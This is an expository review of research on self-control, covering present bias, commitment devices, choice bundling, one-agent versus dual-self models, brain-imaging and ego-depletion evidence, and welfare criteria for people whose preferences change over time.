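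Coller, Harrison and Rutström (2010), in *Latent Process Heterogeneity in Discounting Behavior*, allowed for differences in how people discount. About half of their subjects appeared to use exponential discounting and half quasi-hyperbolic. *Mixture models of delay discounting and smoking behavior* applied a similar method to the answers that 1,205 current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked each gave to 27 questions about delayed rewards. The exponential and hyperbolic formulas each accounted for about half of the choices, and the two together fitted better than either alone.

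The share of choices that fit exponential discounting isn't necessarily the share of people who discount exponentially. Half of the choices could fit because some people always discount exponentially and others never do, or because everyone does so some of the time.

The smokers discounted the future more steeply than people who had never smoked, but they weren't more likely to discount hyperbolically. Someone who discounts steeply but exponentially can smoke every day without ever having planned to stop. If these answers carry over to cigarettes, smoking alone doesn't show that a person has an internal conflict, and some of the smokers who look most impatient may have no such conflict.

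Ainslie thinks people learn to choose consistently. Animals and children discount hyperbolically, so he presumes that consistent adults once did too, and that they have learned to compensate without changing the underlying curve. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because both consistent and inconsistent choices fit it. Adults may instead choose consistently because they treat money as something they can save, borrow and exchange.

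The work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues gives some support to both explanations. Nearly 60 per cent of participants had a β close to 1 for money, but only about 25 per cent did for work, and a person's β for one barely predicted their β for the other (the correlation was −0.05). So people who are consistent about money aren't consistent in general. They may have learned rules that cover only money, or money may not tempt them. Following the same people as they grow up would help to separate these explanations.

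### Who wants to be bound?

Demand for commitment seems to be better evidence of conflict than a change of mind. A consistent person normally has no use for commitment, but could change their mind for many reasons.

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether people set themselves binding deadlines and whether those deadlines help. Professionals taking a course at MIT had to write three papers. In one class, they could set their own deadlines but would lose marks for missing them. The safest choice for a consistent person was to make all three papers due on the last day, since nothing stopped them from finishing early. Most people set earlier deadlines anyway, but they got lower marks than a class whose teacher had spaced the deadlines evenly. In a second study, 60 students proofread three texts for pay. Those with evenly spaced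 deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest.

The participants seem to have known that they procrastinate but not how to deal with it. This is equally compatible with partial naivety and with a planner who misjudges the doers.

The best-known field experiment is *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin. A bank in the Philippines offered 710 current and former clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they chose. Although the account paid no extra interest, 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in a control group. The first group includes people who declined the offer, so the difference doesn't just reflect keen savers choosing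 to open accounts.

Before the offer, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin also asked clients hypothetical questions about money, rice and ice cream. Women whose answers about money showed present bias were more likely to open the account, but the pattern didn't hold for men. Some clients may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives as well as from themselves, and protection from relatives could appeal even to someone with time-consistent preferences.

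In the Berkeley experiment, participants could choose in the fourth week to give their advance plans a 90 per cent chance of counting, instead of 10 per cent. When this was free, 59 per cent chose it. Those who did had a β for work of 0.84 over the first three weeks, compared with 0.97 for those who preferred to stay flexible. The link between a lower β and choosing to commit also appeared when Augenblick and colleagues used each person's estimated β, but not when they classified people as present-biased or not. Most other explanations for putting off work, such as a task turning out to be harder than expected, would give people a reason to want flexibility.

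When the commitment cost 25 cents, though, 91 per cent preferred flexibility. Little was at stake, since people who chose commitment had put off an average of only 3.6 tasks, or about three minutes' work.

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, people who would resist a temptation still gain by removing it, because resisting takes unpleasant effort. If many participants had kept to their plans only through such effort, they too should have chosen commitment. Instead, demand for commitment was concentrated among people who had changed their plans, as models with sophisticated successive selves predict. This evidence is weak, because nobody measured how hard the others found it to keep to their plans, and some of them may not have felt tempted at all.

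Some people accept commitments that can cost them money. *Self-Control at Work*, by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, reports a year-long experiment in which data-entry workers were offered contracts that paid less if they missed a target and nothing extra if they met it. Some workers chose these contracts and produced more as a result. Those who worked hardest just before payday, a sign of present bias, were especially likely to benefit. But workers set cautious targets, at around a sixth of average output.

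### Refusals, failures and mistakes

Most of the Philippine clients declined the locked account, and 41 per cent of the Berkeley participants declined commitment when it was free. People may refuse because they are naive, value flexibility, have no conflict to manage, or already have a personal rule that works. All of the models are consistent with low demand for commitment, so low demand is little help in choosing between them.

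Cases where commitment fails are more informative. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes a savings account, also in the Philippines, whose clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised savings considerably on average, but 55 per cent of the clients who signed up defaulted. The explanation that best fitted the data was that they had chosen penalties too small to keep them depositing. People who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up and less likely to default.

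Here, the people who bound themselves were more often those who understood themselves only partly, and many of them paid a penalty without getting the benefit. Demand for commitment is usually read as a sign of self-understanding, as in the simplest version of Strotz's model, where the people who bind themselves are those who understand themselves best.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), a gym experiment by Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, raises a further doubt. The researchers offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too rarely. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But the researchers also offered some members contracts that penalised them for going too often, and about half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second. It is hard to see why anyone would need both. Some had probably misunderstood the offer, or agreed because it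 sounded like a good thing to do. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

Taking up a commitment therefore doesn't by itself prove that a far-sighted self is protecting its plans. The evidence is stronger when the person has previously abandoned similar plans, as in Berkeley, or turns down a commitment that would push them towards the opposite choice.

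### Save More Tomorrow

In Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's programme, Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into a pension, so they didn't have to give anything up immediately. They could leave the programme whenever they liked.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, review what happened at the first company to try it. Of 315 employees, 286 agreed to see a financial consultant. He had found that people did nothing if the software recommended a large increase, so he usually capped the increase he recommended at 5 per cent of pay. Of those who saw him, 28 per cent raised their contributions at once, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent did neither. More than three-quarters of those who wouldn't save more immediately were therefore willing to do so later.

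Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 that 80 per cent of those who joined were still in the programme after their fourth pay rise. Over 40 months, their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay. Employees who had accepted an immediate increase were saving about 9 per cent by the end. Employees were not randomly assigned to the programme, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the change it caused. Still, employees who had just refused to save more would have been unlikely to nearly quadruple their saving rate without it.

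Present bias explains why people prefer to start saving later, but not why they stay in the plan. Once the pay rise arrives, the person could spend it now, so a present-biased self that can leave freely should do so. Shefrin and Thaler's mental accounts offer an explanation, since the extra contribution comes out of each rise before the employee can spend it, and take-home pay never falls. But people may also keep saving because they put off leaving, just as they usually put off saving. The results fit a planner with mental accounts better than a pure contest between successive selves, but inertia would produce much the same pattern. The results provide no evidence that employees saw each pay rise as a test of their resolve.

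### Choosing for a whole series

Experiments on bundling test Ainslie's theory more directly. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats two levers. One delivered sugar water immediately, in amounts from 25 to 150 microlitres, while the other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press brought one reward. In the other half, it brought three, one every six seconds, each with the same amount and delay. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when it came in threes. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, so that neither lever was overwhelmingly better.

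Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, tested 252 American adults online, using hypothetical money. Participants chose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and the computer adjusted the delay until the two seemed about equally good. In other rounds, the money came in three or nine instalments, with the totals unchanged so that larger amounts would not make people more patient. Each instalment of the smaller sum came one delay earlier than the matching instalment of the larger sum.

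The table gives the average delay at which participants found the two options equally good. The predictions come from applying each formula to the average answer for a single payment.

| Payments per choice | Observed delay | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | 266 days | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days | about 410 days | 266 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 650 days | 266 days |

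The hyperbolic formula predicts well, although individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to conclude that it matched the participants' choices. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also predicts longer waits for bundles, but with most of the increase coming from the first few payments. Under this model, anyone willing to wait at all for a single payment should wait less than a quarter longer for nine payments than for three, but the participants' average wait rose by about 60 per cent. This favours Ainslie's hyperbolic curve over economists' quasi-hyperbolic simplification, at least for hypothetical money.

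Bundling also works for losses. In a study of cigarette smokers, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, bundling led smokers to give delayed outcomes more weight, and the effect was larger for losses than for gains. This could matter outside the laboratory, since the harm from smoking is a long series of delayed losses.

In these experiments, however, the experimenter enforced the series. The rats couldn't change levers after the first delivery. The results show that a series of rewards can influence choice more than a single reward, but they don't show that people can hold themselves to a series. A planner who had to make one decision for several occasions might also choose more patiently.

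Two other experiments tested whether people need the enforcement. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes their design. Some participants chose freely between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards on several occasions, for example every two weeks. Others had to choose once for the whole series. A third group also chose freely each time, but the experimenters suggested beforehand that their first choice would probably predict their later ones. People who heard this suggestion became more patient than those who chose freely without it, and those who chose once for the whole series became more patient still.

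Bundling increased patience in three of the four experiments in the review. The suggestion alone made smokers more patient when choosing between sums of money. In the other experiment, by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, it increased patience for food, but Stein and Madden note that its effect for money fell short of statistical significance.

The suggestion's effect is the best experimental evidence for bargaining, because the suggestion changed only how people saw their present choice. Strotz's model doesn't obviously explain this effect unless the suggestion changes what the present self expects later selves to do, which would bring the model close to Ainslie's. But participants may also have guessed what the experimenter hoped to see, or the suggestion may have made them think further ahead. It would help to know whether the suggestion lowered their confidence after an impatient choice.

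### Rules in ordinary life

Ainslie's theory also requires people to learn from their own conduct and to expect to do so. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tested both requirements in *Learning About One's Self* (2022). About 200 adults did a tedious task on two occasions a week apart and predicted beforehand how much they would do. They were present-biased and at first too optimistic, but after the first session they corrected their predictions about as much as they should have. Before that session, though, they underestimated how much they would learn from it.

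This is awkward for Ainslie, because a lapse can deter only people who foresee its effect on their confidence. He objects that nobody had asked the participants to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their predictions as resolutions. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't provide direct evidence that people foresee this effect, which is crucial to his account.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even thinner. Angela Duckworth and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no recent research on personal rules as a self-control strategy for students. The studies of smokers who feel no urge on the Sabbath and drinkers whose abstinence collapses after one lapse fit Ainslie's account, but they weren't designed to compare it with the alternatives. Researchers could test it better by following people who have just made a personal rule and asking them each week how confident they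 are of keeping it. If Ainslie is right, their confidence should fall most after lapses without an excuse, and the people whose confidence falls furthest should be the most likely to give up.

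## Is there really more than one decision-maker in a person?

Someone who pays to keep cake out of reach is in some kind of conflict, but a single decision-maker who finds temptation unpleasant would pay too. Changes of mind are even weaker evidence of more than one decision-maker, because people also change their minds when they learn something, misjudge how long a wait will feel, or start thinking about something else.

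### One agent who dislikes temptation

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) presents the strongest one-agent theory. The decision-maker chooses a menu in the morning, for example by picking a restaurant, and a meal from that menu at lunchtime. An item can change the menu's value to the person even if they never eat it.

Each item has two values. Its u measures how good it is when it is the only thing on the menu, and its v measures how tempting it is. The person eats whatever has the highest sum of the two. The value of a menu A is that sum minus the v of the most tempting item on it:

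U(A) = max (u + v) − max v

Suppose salad has a u of 6 and a v of 0, while cake has a u of 3 and a v of 2. The last row of the table shows what happens if the cake's v is 4 instead.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cake only | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Salad and cake | 6 (eats salad) | 2 | 4 |
| Salad and more tempting cake | 7 (eats cake) | 4 | 3 |

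When the menu has both, the person eats the salad, but having to resist the cake reduces the menu's value by 2, to 4. In the morning, they would give up as much as 2 to go somewhere that serves no cake, even though they would eat salad in either place. When the cake's v is 4, they give in, and the menu is worth 3. That is the same as cake alone, so having salad on the menu doesn't help them.

This person's preferences never change. Eating the more tempting cake is worth 3 + 4 − 4 = 3, while resisting it is worth 6 + 0 − 4 = 2. The person accepts this ranking both in the morning and at lunchtime, but in the morning they object to having the cake on the menu at all. Strotz's noon self, by contrast, wants the evening self to leave the dessert uneaten.

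Nobody can observe u and v directly, but choices between menus reveal them. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits the formula if and only if it meets four conditions. Three extend the usual assumptions about rational choice under risk. The fourth, "set betweenness", requires that a menu combining two others rank no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one. A person who never feels temptation would value the combined menu exactly as much as the better one. If its value falls strictly between the two, as 4 falls between 6 and 3, the person resists temptation but is worse off for having to.

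The model also distinguishes wanting commitment from being able to resist temptation. How much people want commitment depends on how far their temptations differ from what they would choose in advance, while their ability to resist depends on how far their actual choices differ from their temptations. These can vary independently, so someone who buys a commitment device doesn't necessarily have a weak will.

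Set betweenness also implies that only the most tempting item on a menu matters. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. For example, a person who doesn't know whether they will crave something sweet or something salty may prefer a menu of salad and either cake or crisps to a menu of all three. But if the two smaller menus are worth 4 each, set betweenness requires the combined menu to be worth 4 too. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such cases but leave them out to stay close to standard theory. A richer model could include uncertain cravings and still have only one agent.

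More seriously, the model doesn't explain why cake has such a high v at lunchtime. Hyperbolic discounting at least explains the temptation by how soon the cake can be eaten.

### The same choices with two agents

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person choosing lunch has two rankings, one describing what they eat (u + v) and the other what they are tempted to eat (v). In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia see this as the familiar internal conflict, now at the moment of choice, and show that the model can be rewritten as a contest between a planner and a doer.

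In their version, the doer cares only about v and the planner cares about u + v. Each spends some effort to get its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In the original example, the doer gains 2 if the person eats the cake, and the planner gains 1 if they eat the salad (6 instead of 5). In equilibrium, the doer spends 4/9 and the planner 2/9, so the planner wins one time in three. In the morning, the person values the menu at

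1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 4

This is the same value as before, and Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two models give every menu the same value. The models differ only in how they explain the loss of 2, which Gul and Pesendorfer attribute to the unpleasantness of resisting the cake and Bénabou and Pycia to a two in three chance of ending up with a lunch that is worse by 3.

A person's choices between menus therefore can't show whether one agent or two made them. Gul and Pesendorfer note that a person who always gives in to temptation behaves just as Strotz's successive selves would, so some of the same choices can be described in a third way. The proof covers only two stages, though Bénabou and Pycia conjecture that it extends to longer problems. They also have to assume that the person, when choosing a menu, ignores the effort that the planner and doer will spend fighting over it.

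What a person eats at lunch could distinguish these particular models. Gul and Pesendorfer's person always resists the less tempting cake, while Bénabou and Pycia's eats it two days in three. In the second model, a cue that doubles the effectiveness of the doer's effort raises the frequency to four days in five and lowers the menu's value to 3.6. But occasional lapses wouldn't prove that there are two agents, since one agent whose cravings vary in strength from day to day would lapse too.

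A more recent model has the same problem. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) assume that a careful system controls the choice with some fixed probability and picks the best option. Otherwise, a fast system picks at random, favouring options that attract attention. Suppose each system is in control half the time, salad is the best option, and the fast system is three times as likely to pick cake as salad. The person then chooses salad 62.5 per cent of the time and cake 37.5 per cent. If ice cream is added, and the fast system is four times as likely to pick it as salad, cake's share halves to about 19 per cent, while salad's falls only to about 56 per cent. In the standard statistical model of choice, adding ice cream would reduce both shares by the same proportion.

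Masatlioglu and Vu's model makes distinctive predictions, and it fitted one set of data on choices over time better than several standard models. But they point out that it also describes a single person with an unreliable memory, who sometimes remembers which option is best and otherwise picks whatever appeals. They also show that it can describe one decision-maker solving a constrained problem. So even if a pattern of choices requires two processes, both may belong to a single decision-maker.

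### Reversals without any conflict

A perfectly patient person can look like a hyperbolic discounter if they fear that a promised reward won't arrive but don't know how large the risk is. In 1998, Peter Sozou worked out what such a person should believe if the daily risk is constant and they regard small risks as more likely than large ones. If their initial beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, they should put the chance that the promise survives D days at

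1 / (1 + kD)

Multiplying the reward by this chance gives exactly the hyperbolic formula.

The cautious person and the hyperbolic chooser behave differently as time passes. Suppose both have a k of 0.5 per day and have waited ten days to choose between 50 at once and 100 three days later. Because the promise has held for ten days, the cautious person has reason to think the risk is small, and now sees an 80 per cent chance that it will hold for three more (6 divided by 7.5). The 100 is worth 80 to them, so they wait. The hyperbolic chooser values it at 40 and takes the 50. An experimenter can tell these people apart by returning on the tenth day and asking again, much as Halevy asked people about the same rewards a second time, but not by asking about several delays on a single day. The cautious person might also pay to stay free to take the 50 if the promise began to look unreliable, rather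 than pay to commit to the 100.

Another explanation is that people misjudge time. Takahashi (2009), in *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice*, suggests that the sense of time follows the Weber–Fechner law, according to which a sensation grows with the logarithm of its cause. An extra day then feels long when added to a delay of one day and short when added to a delay of a year. If a delay of D days feels like ln(1 + kD) units of time, and the person discounts exponentially at a rate of 1 per unit of felt time, a reward is worth

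A × e^(−ln(1 + kD)) = A / (1 + kD)

This is again the hyperbolic formula. Unlike the cautious person, someone who perceives time this way would reverse their preference as the rewards approached, and might welcome a commitment if they foresaw the reversal. But they would be mistaken about how long three days is, not torn between two things they want. Correcting the mistake should make them more consistent.

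Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, report that people discount a delayed reward less when they see a calendar date than when they see the same delay as a number of days. This finding has been easy to repeat but hard to interpret, because a date may also help people picture the day itself. Reminders of events in a person's own future, such as a haircut appointment, also make people more patient, even when the events have nothing to do with the reward.

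People also weigh rewards differently depending on where they direct their attention. In eye-tracking experiments, making the amounts more noticeable leads participants to look at them longer and give them more weight. How the choice is described also matters. Wang and Monterosso describe an experiment in which some participants said how much cheaper a device would have to be for them to accept a later delivery, while others said how much extra they would pay to get it sooner. Both groups were trading money for time, but the first group's answers implied much steeper discounting. A person whose attention moves from the health benefits of salad to the smell of cake could change their mind in a similar way, without containing a second agent that wanted the cake all along.

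Paying in advance to remove an option that no new information could make worth taking is therefore better evidence of conflict than a reversal. It is strong evidence against the explanation that the person is just cautious, and weaker evidence against the explanation that their attention merely drifts. It is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent, who pays for commitment because having a tempting option available makes the agent worse off.

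### Does the brain have two systems?

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for the conflict in the brain by scanning 14 people as they chose between sums of $5 to $40, available the same day or up to six weeks later. Several regions that respond to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the sums was available that day. Regions at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, which people use for calculation and planning, were active whatever the delay. When participants chose a larger, later sum over money that day, the second group of regions was more active than the first.

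McClure and colleagues concluded that the first system produces β, the extra weight on immediate rewards, and the second produces δ, the steadier discounting of later ones. The doer and the planner therefore each seemed to correspond to a system in the brain.

A brain region that registers the value of any reward would also be more active for money today, because people value money today more. Someone with a k of 0.5 per day, for example, values $40 in two weeks the same as $5 today. McClure and colleagues allowed for differences in value, but they assumed that people discount at a constant rate, which they estimated at 7.5 per cent a week. Their correction therefore wouldn't remove the effect of any extra value that people place on immediate money.

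A better test is whether a brain region discounts the future more steeply than the person does. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie, 2007) describes how Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher ran this test. Ten people made hundreds of choices between $20 immediately and a larger sum six hours to six months later. The experimenters paid out some of these choices on debit cards, which they loaded on the day the money was due. They estimated each person's discount curve from the choices, then scanned the same people making similar choices.

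Glimcher and colleagues "saw no evidence of separable neural agents". In the regions that McClure and colleagues had linked to impatience, activity followed each person's own discount curve. This held for both patient and impatient people, although their discount rates (k) differed by more than a factor of ten. Activity in no region reflected faster or slower discounting than the person's choices did.

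They then offered a new group a mix of the original choices and choices with an extra 60-day delay on every option. Hyperbolic discounting predicts much more patience with the added delay, but participants discounted from the earliest available date just as steeply as before. Someone who follows this "as soon as possible" rule takes the 50 over the 100 whether the 50 is due today or in two months, so they are impatient but never reverse their preference. The rule probably shouldn't be treated as a general law, because 34 of 36 people did reverse in the earlier experiment. Still, the result suggests that a steep discount curve measured on one day is poor evidence of a divided person.

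Both studies were very small, with 10 and 14 participants, but later work mostly supports the single value signal. Wang and Monterosso review studies in which the supposedly impatient brain regions were no more sensitive to immediate rewards than the person's behaviour implied, and the supposedly patient regions were no more sensitive to delayed rewards than it implied.

In the largest analysis so far, *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026) pooled 80 brain-imaging studies with 3,235 participants to see which findings recurred in the same places. The most reliable finding was activity that rose with the value of a delayed reward. Of the 24 studies that looked for it, 62.5 per cent reported a peak near the same point in the striatum.

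If separate systems pushed people towards the sooner and the later reward, reward regions should be more active when people choose the sooner one, and control regions when they choose the later one. Lakhani and colleagues found neither pattern. The largest cluster for choosing the later reward was in the motor cortex, but it may reflect the finger used, because most of the studies that contributed to it had told participants to press with the middle finger for the later reward and the index finger for the sooner one. Twenty studies found no significant increase in activity for choosing the sooner reward and 15 found none for choosing the later one, while only two found no signal of value.

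The control regions do have a role in these choices. They were reliably active while people were choosing, and more active when the two options were close in value. One of the medial prefrontal regions was reliably more active when an immediate reward was on offer. Part of what McClure and colleagues observed has therefore held up, but a single value signal would produce this pattern too.

The method is limited because it compares the locations of peaks, not the strength of the activity, and covers only choices about money. It also left out studies of patterns across many points in the brain, such as *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network*, which finds differences between choices in both sets of regions. Parts of the brain can also share a value signal and still do different jobs. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity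 to vmPFC are associated with temporal discounting* links people's patience to the influence that a control region has on a value region. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification by allowing decision makers to focus on future events* used magnetic stimulation to show that another region helps people concentrate on their own future. These results fit a person with specialised parts, since a region that helps someone imagine next month is no more an agent with its own wishes than the visual cortex is.

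The imaging evidence counts most against models in which the planner and doer occupy different brain regions and value rewards separately. It is much weaker evidence against the other models. Strotz's selves take turns using the same brain, so one would expect a single value signal at any given moment. Ainslie's interests compete for control by offering more reward, which almost requires a common scale. Gul and Pesendorfer argued in 2006 that brain data can't refute a theory that is only about choices. Glimcher and colleagues agree, but think it would be imprudent to ignore evidence that might help explain those choices.

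### Busy minds and tired wills

In Shiv and Fedorikhin's experiment, people remembering a longer number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often, but the number's length made little difference when they saw only photographs of the food. This looks like an impulsive self taking over while the sensible one is busy with the number.

A one-agent theory can explain both results. Suppose remembering the longer number makes temptation twice as hard to resist, which is the same as doubling every v. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, the cake's v rises from 2 to 4 and the person switches from salad to cake. If a photographed cake has a v of 1, the person still chooses the salad when that v doubles to 2.

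The busy participants may also have thought less about their health because they had less attention to spare. In experiments that Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi published in 2015, remembering longer numbers made people more impatient about money and worse at arithmetic. A reduced general ability to think would explain both effects, so they give no particular reason to believe that the task released a second agent. Still, the cake experiment suggests that restraint depends on something that memorising numbers disrupts.

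The evidence that restraint uses up a store of willpower is much weaker. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students near freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some students could eat sweets, while others had to eat radishes. Those who had eaten radishes then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had eaten sweets. Baumeister proposed that using self-control depletes a limited resource. Psychologists called the effect ego depletion, and a 2010 meta-analysis of nearly 200 tests estimated its size at about 0.6 standard deviations, which is medium to large.

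Large replications have found almost no depletion effect. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported a study in which 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people with the same procedure. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the first task hadn't required enough self-control. Vohs then led a second project, in which 36 laboratories tested about 3,500 people using methods that specialists had helped choose, and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Vohs had done much of the original work on depletion, so this result is hard to blame on hostile experimenters.

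Economists including Fudenberg and Levine have built models in which willpower runs down with use, but these models have lost much of their experimental support. The replications tested whether an earlier effort weakens a later one, so they don't refute the cake experiment, in which people had to remember and resist at the same time. Even a clear depletion effect would have been little evidence of more than one agent, since a single agent can also tire.

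### Taking the selves literally

*The Multiple Self* (1986), edited by the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster, includes chapters by Schelling and Ainslie. Elster's introduction surveys many ways of dividing a person, including successive selves, parallel selves, Freud's divided mind and the two halves of a surgically split brain. He is sceptical of nearly all of them. He thinks that, outside pathological cases, there is only one person, who may fail to bring their beliefs together and may have conflicting motives, but who has to sort this out. He rejects the idea that little people inside the head settle these conflicts by fighting among themselves.

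Two people in conflict usually have separate memories and beliefs, and each can plan against the other. The diner at noon and the diner at eight share nearly all their memories, and their planning is one-sided. The diner at noon may ask a friend to hide the dessert, but the diner at eight seldom tries to make tomorrow's resolution fail. An alcoholic who hides a bottle before a period of abstinence comes closer to being two people, but even then the person who promises to stop usually knows where the bottle is.

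Positing separate agents inside a person would also leave the original problem unsolved. If a doer has beliefs and makes plans, it could presumably be conflicted about the cake as well. If it only ever wants the nearest pleasure, "doer" is just a name for a motive. Elster's view seems right for dessert, smoking and saving. Schelling's idea that the two selves might be literally real remains possible, but there is little evidence for it.

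An "as if" model can still be a good one, since economists don't need a literal planner to predict that people will join a Christmas club or that they will spend a small windfall more readily than a large one. Embrey notes that models of this kind can predict choices remarkably well in particular situations, even though they don't describe the process behind the choice. Several models can make the same prediction, so a correct prediction is evidence for what they have in common, such as a conflict between what a person wants in advance and what tempts them at the time.

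The process matters more to someone who wants to change the behaviour. Embrey points out that in standard theory, a person can make a poor choice because they underestimate how likely the later harm is, underestimate how bad it will be, or discount it too heavily. Dual-self models add a fourth possibility, that the person sometimes acts without considering the future at all. Better information might help a smoker who underestimates the risk of cancer, while one who lights up after every meal without thinking might do better to keep the cigarettes in another room. An economist who saw only how much each smoked could describe both with the same β.

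## By whose preferences should a divided person's welfare be judged?

Economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they would choose for themselves. This test fails for a diner who decides at noon to skip dessert and at eight to order it. Taking dessert off the menu would give the diner what they chose at noon but deny them what they chose at eight. To decide whether this makes the diner better off, an economist needs a welfare criterion. The criteria proposed for people whose choices conflict differ mainly in how much an economist must assume about which choices, or which selves, ought to count.

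### Judging by the earlier preference

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge outcomes by what the person wanted before the temptation arrived, a standard called the long-run criterion. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this means setting β to 1 and leaving δ unchanged. If δ is 1, someone who takes 50 now instead of 100 in three days is worse off by 50, however much they wanted the 50 at the time.

The long-run criterion seems to impose nothing on people from outside. As Caliendo and Findley describe the reasoning, a policymaker who follows it helps people reach goals they had before their self-control failed. Critics think the policymaker is favoring one self over another. Gul and Pesendorfer object that the criterion protects the interests of "nonexistent former selves", and the economist Ariel Rubinstein asks why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare. In a model of successive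 selves, the self who planned dinner at noon no longer exists at eight o'clock, when a different self has to go without.

Supporters can reply that the person holds the earlier preference more often. On every day before Tuesday, a quasi-hyperbolic person weighs Tuesday against Wednesday by δ alone. β tilts the comparison towards Tuesday only on Tuesday itself. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008, final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel raise two objections to deciding by a count. First, there is more than one way to count. If economists weighted choices by how often people actually face them, the short-run preference might win. Second, Tuesday's preference may be the better guide, because people may understand a need most accurately when they feel it.

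Asking the person which of their choices should count can't settle whether choices made in advance are a better guide to their welfare than choices made in the moment. They would have to answer before the temptation arrived, so their answer would itself be a choice made in advance.

### Giving both motives equal weight

In *The Resolution Game*, Migrow and Uhl (2011) say economists pay too much attention to the planner's interests. They cite Daniel Read's point that the person who acts may know something the planner couldn't, such as how appealing an indulgence turns out to be. In their model, a planning self makes a resolution, such as having no more than three drinks at a party, and an enjoying self later decides whether to keep it. They judge the result as an impartial self would, treating both motives as legitimate. They use the economist John Harsanyi's idea of someone who has an equal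 chance of being either self and doesn't know which. Such a person would want to maximize the sum of the two selves' utilities.

Suppose 10 units of satisfaction are at stake, and keeping to a fairly generous limit uses up 1 of them in the effort of paying attention. In one version of the model, the planning self then gets 7.5 units and the enjoying self gets 1.5. If the enjoying self breaks the resolution, the planning self gets nothing, and the discomfort of breaking it destroys part of the total, say half. The enjoying self prefers 5 units to 1.5, so it breaks the resolution, and the total falls from 9 to 5. Migrow and Uhl conclude that people break resolutions more often than an impartial self would want. But the impartial self would approve of breaking the resolution if doing so destroyed less than 1 unit.

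Migrow and Uhl also conclude that people rely too much on outside commitment devices, such as handing over their car keys to stop themselves from drinking. The planning self uses a device to enforce complete abstinence and ignores what the enjoying self loses. In the example, a device that reduces the planning self's payoff by 2 units leaves it with 8, which it prefers to 7.5, although the two selves together would get 9 from a resolution that held. This conclusion is weaker than the first, because Migrow and Uhl compare the device with a resolution to which the enjoying self responds in the way that is best for the whole person. If the enjoying self would have broken the resolution, for a total of 5, the device makes the person better off.

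The impartial self's judgment also depends on how much weight each self gets. Migrow and Uhl think equal weights are natural but mention an alternative, which is to weight each self by how much of the time it occupies the person's mind. For someone who wants a drink for one hour a day, this would give nearly all the weight to the planner.

### When every self agrees

Under the multiself Pareto criterion, one outcome is better than another only if at least one of the person's successive selves is better off and none is worse off. An economist who uses it does not have to choose how much weight to give each self. Caliendo and Findley use a strict version, in which every self must gain, to test the long-run criterion. They ask whether the plan that the earliest self would commit to is also better for all the later selves than what happens when each acts for itself.

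In one example, a tree's fruit is worth 1 unripe and 2 ripe, with β at 0.4 and δ at 1. The self who plants the tree has no fruit to eat yet and wants all of it to ripen.

If the tree bears only one fruit, the owner can eat it at either of two dates, and these are the decision points. The self who decides at the first date prefers to eat the fruit at once, because that is worth 1 to this self and waiting is worth only 0.8. Committing to wait would make this self worse off, so the criterion can't rank the two outcomes.

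With three decision points, there are two fruits. The first deciding self values eating both unripe at 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and letting both ripen at 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6. The planting self and the two later selves also prefer ripe fruit, so every self prefers commitment.

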